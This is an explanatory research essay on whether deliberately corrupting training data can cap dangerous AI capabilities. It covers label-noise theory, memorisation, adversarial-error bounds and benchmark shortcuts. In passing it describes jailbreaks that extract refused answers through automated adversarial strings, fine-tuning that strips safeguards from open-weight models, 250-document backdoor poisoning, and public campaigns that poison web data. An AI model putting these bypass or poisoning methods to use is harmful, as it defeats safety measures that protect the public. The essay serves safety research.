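# Can deliberately corrupted training data reliably cap dangerous AI capabilities?

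## What would it mean to cap an ability by corrupting training data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To train one, the developer collects an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and runs an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, its weights, until its predictions fit the text. What the model can do therefore depends heavily on the corpus, and a corpus gathered from the public web includes virology, chemistry and computer security. A body of knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, such as parts of virology, is a *hazardous domain*.

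Some researchers have proposed training models on deliberately wrong information about a hazardous domain, so that the models stay incompetent there even after a user removes their safeguards. The aim is a *capability cap*, an upper limit on what a model can do in the domain that holds against a stated attacker with a stated budget. A model that holds only false information about the domain has no true information to reveal. However, models are routinely trained on data that contains errors, and they often learn the correct information anyway.

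### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Training runs in stages, the longest of which is *pretraining*. In this stage the model processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. Developers often end pretraining with *annealing*, in which they lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) towards zero while shifting the corpus to selected, high-quality text. *Fine-tuning* follows and uses far less data. Developers use it mainly to shape how the model responds, for instance to make it answer questions or decline some of them.

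In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents, and then annealed them on another 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing text was web pages not used in pretraining, about 30% was academic writing, and the rest was instruction-following examples. The annealing stage was a tenth as long as pretraining but much denser in science, so a developer who wants to control what a model learns about biology has to watch the data in both stages.

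The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to turn down dangerous requests. The model becomes less willing to answer but keeps most of its ability to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training. It quotes an earlier account of the mechanism by Jain and colleagues (2023), in which fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the existing capabilities and a little more fine-tuning removes it.

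Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, reworded one biology question and one computer-security question until Yi-34B, an openly available model, refused to answer them. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would get past the refusal. The search extracted the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps, so the answers were still in the model's weights. The experiment covered only two questions, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives broader evidence that sophisticated attackers can get past models' safeguards, still succeeding about half the time when given ten attempts.

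Refusal training can damage a model's knowledge, but not in a way that helps a developer who wants the model to be ignorant of one subject. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two orders of training. Models that learned first to admit ignorance and then to refuse dangerous requests kept their factual accuracy. In models trained in the reverse order, factual accuracy fell substantially, and general ability also fell.

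### Four things to do with a dangerous page

Suppose the subject to suppress is sponge cake, and the training data contains a thousand pages that all give the same recipe: equal weights of butter, sugar, flour and egg, baked for 25 minutes at 180 °C.

The developer can keep the pages and rely on refusal training, but the model still learns the recipe, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) can extract it.

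The developer can delete the pages with sponge recipes before training, which is called *filtering*. The remaining data still covers muffins, ovens and what heat does to egg, so the model might piece together something close to a sponge recipe. If a user pastes a recipe into the conversation, the model can follow it as well as any other text.

*Random corruption* keeps the pages but adds random errors to them. One page now gives 140 °C, another gives 230 °C, and another swaps the sugar for salt. No single error recurs often, so the correct values can still be recovered from the data. If a third of the pages are left uncorrupted, 180 °C is still by far the most common temperature. Even if every page is corrupted, the wrong temperatures will average out near 180 °C if they fall evenly on both sides of it.

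*Systematic falsification* replaces the true statements with false ones that agree with each other. Every sponge recipe now gives 120 °C and 70 minutes. A baking column includes the false claim that a hotter oven makes the crumb collapse, and a textbook chapter includes a made-up reason. Nothing on the sponge pages points to 180 °C any more. The rest of the corpus still contradicts these claims, including the muffin recipes and oven manuals, which the developer left alone because people need them. Making the false pages agree also takes planning. Software that rewrites each page separately will produce pages that look plausible individually but contradict each other, so the result is closer to random corruption than it appears.

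"Train it on bad data" could mean adding scattered errors or adding consistent falsehoods, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Finding that scattered errors have little effect on models doesn't show how they respond to a coherent falsehood, and finding that a model learned a false fact from many consistent documents tells us little about the effect of noise.

### The claim to test

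In October 2023, Christopher Rodriguez argued for planting falsehoods in training data, in a four-week project for a course on pandemics run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety and biosecurity. He argued that users can defeat refusal training with clever prompts or direct changes to the weights. If dangerous text is left out of the corpus, users can supply the missing information by fine-tuning the model on it or putting it in the prompt, which he called data supplementation. He added that refusal training and leaving out dangerous text both take a lot of labour and make the model less useful to ordinary people.

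His remedy was to inject disinformation about dangerous topics, such as mistakes in laboratory protocols. He also suggested errors that would steer a would-be terrorist towards services likely to alert the authorities. He thought the greatest benefit would be that the disinformation, once "stably incorporated into a model", would reappear whenever the related context came up, even for users who had jailbroken the model or given it extra information on the topic.

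That combines two claims, that the falsehood persists through jailbreaks and that it persists through added correct data. The first seems plausible, because a jailbreak removes the refusal, and a model that has only the 120 °C recipe will still give that recipe. The second is a much stronger claim. The model would have to keep to the planted falsehood even when an attacker chooses which true text to add and how much, and the model sees that text last. Filtering doesn't stop an attacker who pastes in the missing page. Falsification would be the better defence if it did, but otherwise it is hard to see what it adds.

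The objection about labour is weaker. To replace the dangerous pages, a developer must first find them, as with filtering, and then write the replacements. O'Brien and colleagues automated the search, using less than 1% of their training compute. A developer could skip the search by adding false pages without removing the true ones, but the model would then train on both.

The idea has appeared in research since the course project. O'Brien and colleagues tested much the same hypothesis, that teaching a model wrong information would resist attack better than filtering alone, but found little support for it. Casper and colleagues list planting incorrect beliefs about hazardous procedures as an open problem and a possible complement to refusal training and *unlearning* (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge). They note problems with getting such beliefs to generalise,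 with scale, and with side effects on related knowledge.

### When outsiders do the corrupting

Most news about poisoned training data concerns something other than capping a particular ability. In January 2026 the technology site Futurism described Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect faulty data. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers say they regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and want to damage it, so the project targets AI in general rather than a single hazardous domain.

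Others have joined in, for various reasons. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group on data poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. It also recounts how such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on web pages at the moment of answering, so the episode may show nothing about what ends up in a model's weights. Propaganda also reaches Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 English-language articles from the pro-Russian Pravda network there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a very small share of the archive's billions of pages.

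Even a small number of corrupted documents can affect a model, however. The UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular phrase, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not need more. But a trigger phrase has almost no ordinary text competing with it, while a false account of a well-documented science competes with a large body of accurate text. The finding therefore doesn't imply that 250 false documents could cap a model's ability in biology.

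Outsiders such as Poison Fountain can only add false data to a developer's training corpus. A developer who corrupts its own corpus can also remove accurate data, set the ratio of false to true, test the result and keep a clean copy for trusted users. Poison Fountain's data has to get past developers who will try to filter it out, whereas a developer's cap has to hold against anyone who obtains the finished model.

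### What would make a cap reliable

The claim that a model can't do something has no definite meaning unless we specify who is trying to make the model do it, what access and resources they have, and how we would test the claim.

What a cap can achieve depends most on how people access the model. With a *hosted* model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send prompts and may be able to fine-tune through a controlled service. The developer can monitor or block them, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the parameters, switch off external filters and train further, and no one can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues put the downloads of one such model, gpt-oss-120b, at over three million a month. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard. For open weights,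 then, a cap can only raise the *recovery cost*, which is the data, training steps or money an attacker needs to bring the ability back to a stated level.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this exact for attacks by fine-tuning. Let θ be the released weights, A an attack (a choice of optimiser, step size and so on), and L the model's error on the attacker's data. The recovery time is

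τ(θ; A) = the smallest number of updates t at which the expected error E[L(θₜ)] is ε or less,

where ε is the level of error that counts as success. A guarantee against one attack is a lower bound on τ for that A. A robust guarantee must hold for the fastest attack in a whole family. The same definition can require that the model stay useful elsewhere, which rules out the trivial cap of a model that can do nothing.

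A toy model of theirs shows why we have to specify the attack. The model has a single weight that starts at zero. It trains once on a "harmful" example whose answer is either +1 or −1, then on many harmless examples whose answer is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the harmful example moves the weight to ±0.1, and each harmless example shrinks it by a tenth. After fifty harmless examples, the weight is about ±0.0005, and the model's output is so close to 0 that it appears to have forgotten the answer. An attacker who fine-tunes the model starts almost from scratch, but one who inspects the weight can read the answer from its sign.

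Attack budgets are also hard to define. Studies measure them in tokens, steps, compute or effort, which makes results hard to compare, and Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also sets the budget after the defender has finished, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that there are few realistic situations in which someone can run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000. A cap tested up to some number of steps is only known to hold that far. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is good data, which could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars to assemble. Corrupting training data relies on the same bottleneck, because an attacker would need *clean data*, correct information about the domain, to undo it.

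### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

Researchers can hardly publish a test of how well a model helps to build a weapon, so most of them use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, and removed any they judged too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set and found that their two models scored about as well on those as on the public test, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP-Bio scores track the dangerous knowledge the public test leaves out.

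A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into useful help. High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of about 86% for two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b.

Some of the test's questions can be answered without the relevant knowledge, which matters a good deal when comparing similar scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three models the options without the questions, and these scored between 50% and 55%. All three guessed right on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. The researchers removed those and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version. They also built a second version, with 1,076 questions, that never shows the options together and scores the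 model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

| Version of WMDP-Bio | O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 72.4% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 89.1% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| Options never shown together (1,076) | 36.3% | 46.3% |

The unfiltered model's lead over chance shrinks from 28 points to 18 on the robust questions and to 11 when it cannot compare the options. Not all of the lost lead came from cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes picking the odd one out from inferring the missing question, and inferring the question takes some knowledge of the subject. The robust version therefore probably discards a few correct answers that drew on knowledge, along with the lucky guesses.

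No version of the benchmark measures whether a model can complete a task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this warning about the chemistry part, which doesn't test whether a model can help someone over a conversation or use its knowledge in a task with several steps.

Falsified data can also push a model's score below chance. On a four-option multiple-choice test, an ignorant model should score about 25%, but a model that has learned a consistent falsehood can score lower when that falsehood is among the wrong options. A user who suspects this can rule out whatever answer the model picks.

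## Why can models learn the right answer from mostly wrong labels?

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that scattering random errors through the dangerous part of a corpus is a poor way to hide the truth from a model. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, and it learns from examples that pair an input with a label. Researchers call errors in the labels *label noise* and have studied it since the 1980s because the people who label data make mistakes. Their results carry over to language models to some extent, since predicting the next token is also classification, with one class for every token in the vocabulary.

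### A hundred random labels for every correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added label noise to three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They kept every correct label and added α randomly labelled examples for each one, mostly by reusing the same images. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant less correct data. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones.

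The trained networks were tested on correctly labelled images. A small convolutional network (a design suited to images) trained on MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised 91% of the digits. A much larger network scored over 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time. Simpler models did worse. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, scored only 40% on the version of MNIST with the highest share of random labels, compared with about 10% for guessing.

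The correct label is still the most common one, which helps explain the MNIST result. Suppose an image of a 7 appears once with the correct label and 100 times with a label drawn evenly at random from the ten digits. About ten of the random labels will also be "7", so "7" gets about 11 of the 101 labels, or 10.9%. Every other digit gets about 10, or 9.9%, which is one percentage point less.

That lead of one label is too small to identify the right answer for a single image, because chance typically separates two digits' totals by four or five among 100 random labels. But MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and the network treats similar images similarly. Across all the 7s, the 600,000 random labels include about 60,000 for each digit, and the 6,000 correct labels bring the total for "7" to about 66,000. Chance typically separates two such totals by only about 350, far less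 than the lead of 6,000. As the data grows, the lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

This pooling also explains why the method needs so much data. With ten random labels per correct one, Rolnick and colleagues' network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. With fifty, it needed about 10,000, for a training set of 510,000 examples. The networks did badly below such a threshold and gained little from extra data above it. A fact that appears on only three pages of a corpus has few similar examples to pool, so random errors might keep a model from learning it, even though they can't keep a model from learning a common fact.

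### How the errors cancel during training

For each batch, training averages the small weight changes that would make each example's label more probable. The changes from random labels favor all ten classes about equally, so they roughly cancel, while the changes from correct labels on similar images favor the same class and add up.

If this explanation is right, larger batches should help, because more of the noise cancels before each update. Rolnick and colleagues found that they do, in a comparison of batch sizes from 32 to 256. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on correct labels with a modified loss (the quantity that training tries to make small). For α random labels per correct one and m classes, it is proportional to

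H = −log ŷ(true class) − (α/m) · Σₖ log ŷₖ,

where ŷₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term is small when the network favours the right class, and the second is smallest when it gives every class the same probability. Trained this way, the network lost no accuracy as α rose. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that noise shrinks the *effective batch size*, and that a developer can partly make up for it with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

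This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. A network that fitted the diluted MNIST data perfectly would therefore assign a probability of 10.9% to the right digit and 9.9% to each of the others. Always choosing the most probable digit would give the right answer every time, while sampling from these probabilities would give a wrong answer about nine times in ten. Random corruption therefore lowers the model's confidence well before it removes the knowledge. Anyone who can read the probabilities, or ask the same question many times and count the answers, can recover it.

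Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, tested this with text by training GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, on about nine billion tokens and adding one random target for every correct one. The model's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that had learned the language just as well, but had also learned that half of its targets were random, would halve the probability of every real token, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The actual rise was 0.72, so this halving could explain nearly all of it. Still, training with this much noise failed to converge until Peng and Jin made the batches twelve times larger.

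In Peng and Jin's experiments, wrong labels hurt an image generator much more than a classifier. When half the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, while the share of the generator's pictures that matched the requested class fell from 94% to 41%. Peng and Jin attribute the difference to how little information a class label gives the generator. A simpler explanation may be that a classifier picks the likeliest answer, while a generator samples from everything it has learned. A generator that faithfully reproduced its training data would therefore draw the wrong kind of object about half the time.

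The amount of correct data mattered here too. With half the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 62% to 51% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but rose from 73.8% to 74.8% on the full set of 1.28 million images. Peng and Jin attribute the rise to the extra training they gave the noisy runs.

### How much data the noise costs

A theory older than deep learning puts a price on the noise. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered yes-or-no labels that flip independently with probability η. Their example is a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by sight, while some of the searches give the wrong result. The officer has a finite list of rules to choose from. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the noisy records in two situations: the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the rule is right and the record is wrong. Its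 expected rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

As long as η is below one half, a better rule has a lower expected rate of disagreement with the records. Noise multiplies the gaps between rules' expected rates by 1 − 2η. With enough records to detect these smaller gaps, the officer can find the best rule by picking the one with the fewest disagreements.

How many records is enough? In the form that Diochnos (2026) gives in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, the officer needs at most

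m = 2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

records, where N is the number of rules, ε is the error rate that the officer will accept and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse rule. Angluin and Laird's officer accepts 20% error and wants to be 98% sure of doing no worse. With 1,000 rules, the formula gives about 580 records when the noise is negligible, 2,300 when η is 0.25 and 57,600 when η is 0.45. The last number is 100 times the first, because 1 − 2η has fallen to 0.1 and the formula squares it. At η = 0.49, the factor is 2,500.

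A better method wouldn't remove the need for extra labels. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs to reliably tell two rules apart under this kind of noise. Near η = 0.5, this bound also grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

The guarantee requires that the true rule is on the list, that the flips are independent, and that every example has the same chance of a flip, below one half. The officer doesn't need to know η, because the best rule's rate of disagreement gives an estimate of it. But the theorem only limits the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be NP-hard even for very simple kinds of rule, so no known method is fast in every case.

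With more than two classes, learners can tolerate more noise. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that for K classes the limit is a share of (K − 1)/K wrong labels, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Let ρ be the share of wrong labels, spread evenly over the wrong classes. If a class has probability p of being the true one for some input, it appears as the noisy label with probability

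q = ρ/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · p.

The multiplier in front of p is positive whenever ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so the most likely true class is also the most likely noisy label. In the most diluted MNIST data, 90 of every 101 labels are wrong. That is 89.1%, just under the 90% limit for ten classes, and the multiplier is 1/101, which is the one-point lead described earlier. GPT-2 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so the limit for uniformly random tokens is above 99.99%.

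Priebe and colleagues assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, that data is unlimited, and that the network's estimated probabilities converge on the true frequencies as the data grows. Mathematicians have proved this convergence for some network designs and training set-ups. In the team's tests, ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lost accuracy only slowly until the noise came near 90%. The theorem gives no sample size, though, and Angluin and Laird's calculations suggest that learning takes far more data when the noise is within a few percentage points of the limit.

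Corrupting even more labels doesn't help the developer. As Peng and Jin point out, evenly spread errors destroy all the information only when exactly (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. Above that fraction, the true class becomes the rarest label, which again gives information about the right answer. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, gave every MNIST training image a random wrong digit. Their network learned which digit each image was not, so it named the right digit for only 0.5% of test images, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

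### When a network memorises the errors

Errors in the labels can cancel out, but a network can also memorise them individually. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can fit completely random labels without needing much longer to train. A network with that much capacity might memorise every error and learn nothing general.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise individual examples. They corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data in MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the corruption consisted of wrong labels, accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they memorised the noise. The likely reason is the same pooling as before. Thousands of examples push the network towards a pattern they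 share, while only one example pushes it towards each arbitrary label.

Researchers can work out exactly the order in which deep linear networks, a simplified kind that only multiplies and adds, learn from data. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), they learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and the noise late. The evidence for realistic networks is mostly experimental, but *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts that many methods for cleaning up noisy data assume the examples a network fits easily are probably the correctly labeled ones.

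Baygorrea and Gomes measured both phases. They trained a small network on MNIST at several levels of noise for 200 passes through the data and tested it on clean images after each pass.

| Share of wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

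With 80% of the labels wrong, accuracy peaked around the third pass. After five passes, the network gave the true digit for 83% of the mislabelled training images. After 200 passes, it had memorised 96% of the wrong labels and recognised only a fifth of new images.

A developer could in principle deliberately train past the peak. But language models rarely go through their pretraining text anywhere near 200 times, so the developer would have to repeat the corrupted pages far more often than the rest. Common techniques also slow memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slows memorisation with little harm to what the network learns from real data.

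A network may also learn the right answer while memorising wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They made 80% of the training answers wrong and trained for 200,000 passes. The networks memorised the wrong answers and did poorly on new sums. Liu and Lu then treated each neuron's weights as a mixture of waves and kept only the strongest wave. This simplified network answered nearly all new sums correctly, so the original network must have learned to add as well as memorising the errors.

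This matters for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can analyze it in the same way. But Liu and Lu knew what to look for because mathematicians had already worked out what a network for modular addition can look like, and virology has no known formula to search for. Their more general method, which sorted neurons into those that hold the rule and those that hold the noise, recovered much less.

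The same experiments show that networks don't always learn patterns first. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones early in training, and so did a network they trained on MNIST. They computed every update from the whole training set, and they suspect that this gave each wrong label more influence. Large language models train on batches that are a tiny part of the corpus, so the usual order may well hold for them, but it depends on the training method.

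### Could random errors hide more than deletion does?

Most of these results compare noisy data with clean data, but a developer would be choosing between corrupting the dangerous pages and deleting them. There is a general argument that random corruption can't do better than deletion.

Imagine an ideal learner that knows how the developer corrupted the pages and has unlimited computing power. Call the corrupted pages C and the rest of the corpus D. The learner has to choose an answer a to some dangerous question, and it suffers a loss L(a) that is higher the further the answer is from the truth. With D alone, it picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. If it also has C, it can adjust its answer to what C contains, but it can always ignore C and answer as before. So, averaging over what C might contain,

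E[ minₐ E[L(a) | D, C] | D ] ≤ minₐ E[L(a) | D].

Adding the corrupted pages never raises the ideal learner's expected loss. The best outcome for the developer is that the loss stays the same, which happens only if the pages contain no usable information about the answer beyond what D provides.

Van Rooyen and Williamson's *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) describes how a learner can use corrupted data. Suppose the developer flips a quarter of the answers to a yes-or-no question, and 60% of the pages now give "yes". If s is the share that gave "yes" before the flipping, then 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.6, so s = 0.7. The same idea works for any corruption that a learner can mathematically invert. Van Rooyen and Williamson proved that such corruption changes the constants in their bound on the error but not the rate at which the bound shrinks as data accumulates. They also show that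 corrupted data is never more useful than the same amount of clean data, so the developer gains something by corrupting the pages, but no more than it would by deleting them.

The argument holds only if the learner knows which pages the developer corrupted. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 true sponge recipes but misses ten, which all give 180 °C. If the developer then adds 1,000 fake recipes with temperatures drawn evenly from ten values, each value appears about 100 times. The counts for any two values typically differ by about 14, so ten extra recipes for 180 °C are too few to stand out reliably. Even an ideal learner then does worse than it would under deletion alone, provided it can't tell the fakes from the real recipes by their style or by how well they fit with the muffin recipes.

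Random errors might therefore be a useful supplement to a filter that misses a few pages. But the number of fakes needed rises with the square of the number of true pages that remain, so hiding 1,000 true recipes as thoroughly as those ten would take about ten million fakes. The method suits facts that are already rare in the data, either naturally or because of filtering.

Real networks also fall short of the ideal learner because they have limited capacity and computing power. In Baygorrea and Gomes's noisiest mixed run, about 12,000 MNIST images still had correct labels. A network trained on those images alone would do well, since Rolnick and colleagues reached 90% accuracy with 2,000 correct labels, even when ten random labels were added for each correct one. An ideal learner that knew the noise process would also recover most of the digits from the mixed labels. The real network did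 so around its third pass through the data, but after 200 passes the wrong labels had reduced its accuracy to 20%. In Peng and Jin's failed runs, all the correct text was in the data, but the batches were too small to average out the noise.

These weaknesses give the developer some protection, but they tend to shrink as models and training improve. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, larger networks tolerated more noise. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST needed to be larger when the data was noisy, and they suggest that the extra capacity lets a network store the errors without disrupting what it has learned from the real data. Liu and Lu found that once their networks were big enough to memorise everything, further increases in size never reduced accuracy on new sums and often improved it.

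Neither more capacity nor more data can correct for a wrong answer that appears more often than the right one. If the fake recipes all give 120 °C, adding more of them only widens that answer's lead. A model can correct for this only if it has other evidence that the recipes are unreliable.

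## Which kinds of corruption do block learning, and what undoes them?

Random errors cancel out because they are spread across many wrong answers. When errors consistently favor the same wrong answer, they add up as correct labels do, and a network learns them just as easily. For example, if 60 of the 100 cat photographs in a ten-class training set are mislabeled, the damage depends on which wrong labels they have.

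| Where the 60 wrong labels fall | Labelled "cat" | Most common wrong label | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the nine other classes | 40 | 6 or 7 | Cat |
| Evenly over "dog" and "deer" | 40 | 30 | Cat |
| All on "dog" | 40 | 60 | Dog |

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, turned this into a general rule. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on s other classes, the true label has a share of 1 − ε and each wrong one has ε/s. The true label stays ahead as long as

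ε < s/(s + 1).

The limit is 90% when errors are spread over all nine wrong classes, as in the previous section, but it drops to 50% when every error falls on the same wrong class, regardless of how many classes there are.

A test on CIFAR-10 moved labels to the one, two or five most similar-looking classes. Accuracy collapsed roughly where the formula predicts, even with CleanLab, which tries to find and remove mislabelled examples.

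| Share of wrong labels | One wrong class (limit 50%) | Two (limit 67%) | Five (limit 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 50.7% |

The network's 4.5% accuracy is well below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned the false labels. But a network that calls every cat a dog may still be good at telling cats from other animals. Someone with a few correctly labelled photographs could work out which names the developer had swapped and swap them back. The same goes for text that a developer falsifies by a fixed rule. If every baking temperature in the corpus is 60 degrees too low, one accurate recipe is enough to correct the rest.

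### Errors concentrated in one place

In the cases discussed so far, every cat photograph had the same chance of a wrong label. Oyen and colleagues also let that chance depend on the individual example. In tests on artificial data, wrong labels did the most harm on the clearest examples, those furthest from the boundary between two classes. These errors significantly lowered accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

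A network pools evidence from similar examples, so the effect of wrong labels depends on their share among those examples. If 10% of all cat labels are wrong and the errors include every Siamese cat, no label teaches the network that a Siamese is a cat. The effect was weaker on real photographs, where Oyen and colleagues chose the errors by visual similarity and did not look for the worst pattern. With CleanLab and 20% wrong labels, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the errors depended on the image. With 60% wrong labels spread over five classes, accuracy was 76.0% when the errors depended on the image and 81.7% when they didn't.

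A developer who falsifies a hazardous domain concentrates errors in this way. The false pages may make up less than 1% of the corpus but nearly all of the pages on their subject. An attacker therefore has little reason to expect the model to have learned that subject correctly just because networks can tolerate 50% or 90% noise across a whole dataset.

### The worst an adversary can do

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much damage an adversary could do by forging whole examples. In terms of the customs officer from the previous section, each record has a probability β of being whatever the adversary likes. The adversary knows the true rule, knows how common each kind of traveller is, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any list of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

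ε/(1 + ε).

A simplified version of their proof shows where this number comes from. Take ε = 0.1, and suppose two rules differ only on travellers with red suitcases, who make up 10% of the traffic. Under one rule all of these travellers are smugglers, and under the other none are. Of 1,000 honest records, 100 concern red suitcases and agree with the true rule. The adversary adds 100 forged records of red suitcases with the opposite result. The officer now has 100 red-suitcase records for each result, and would have the same records if the other rule were true. The officer can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 10%.

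The adversary forged 100 of the 1,100 records, or 9.1%. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the number of forgeries grows in proportion to the number of honest records. By comparison, Angluin and Laird's officer could cope with random errors in just under half of the records.

Under this bound, an adversary who forges 9.1% of the records can force an error of 10%, so the damage is only about as large as the forged share. Kearns and Li also showed that, given enough data and a finite list of rules, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records keeps its error below ε whenever the forged share β is below ε/4. Forging less than 2.5% of the records therefore can't push this learner's error above 10%.

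For a capability cap, however, where the errors fall matters more than the overall error. The officer is wrong only about travellers with red suitcases, and a developer wants a model that is wrong only about the hazardous domain. If that domain makes up 0.1% of the data, the formula gives a forged share of about 0.1%, or one false page for every true one. A developer who also deletes most of the true pages needs fewer false ones.

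Under the worst-case assumption, the officer also has little information. A real officer might notice that the forged records share the same handwriting, or that red suitcases don't fit what else is known about smugglers. And the officer in the theorem never receives a record known to be honest. Only two rules remain possible, so one trustworthy search of a red suitcase would show which is correct, and an attacker with clean data has the equivalent of that search.

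### Images that teach a network nothing

Kearns and Li's adversary is a mathematical device, but researchers have built something similar for photographs and spent years since then breaking and repairing it. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post pictures that would be useless for training. They kept every label correct and changed each colour value in the images by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice.

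Their method looks for changes that make the network's task too easy. Let x be an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image and L the loss of a network f with weights θ. They solve

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255.

The method alternates between training a network for a few steps on the altered images and adjusting their pixels to lower the network's loss. For CIFAR-10, it adjusted the images after every ten training steps and stopped once the network misclassified fewer than 1% of them. Training changes a network's weights only to the extent that its predictions differ from the labels, so an image with almost no loss teaches a new network almost nothing.

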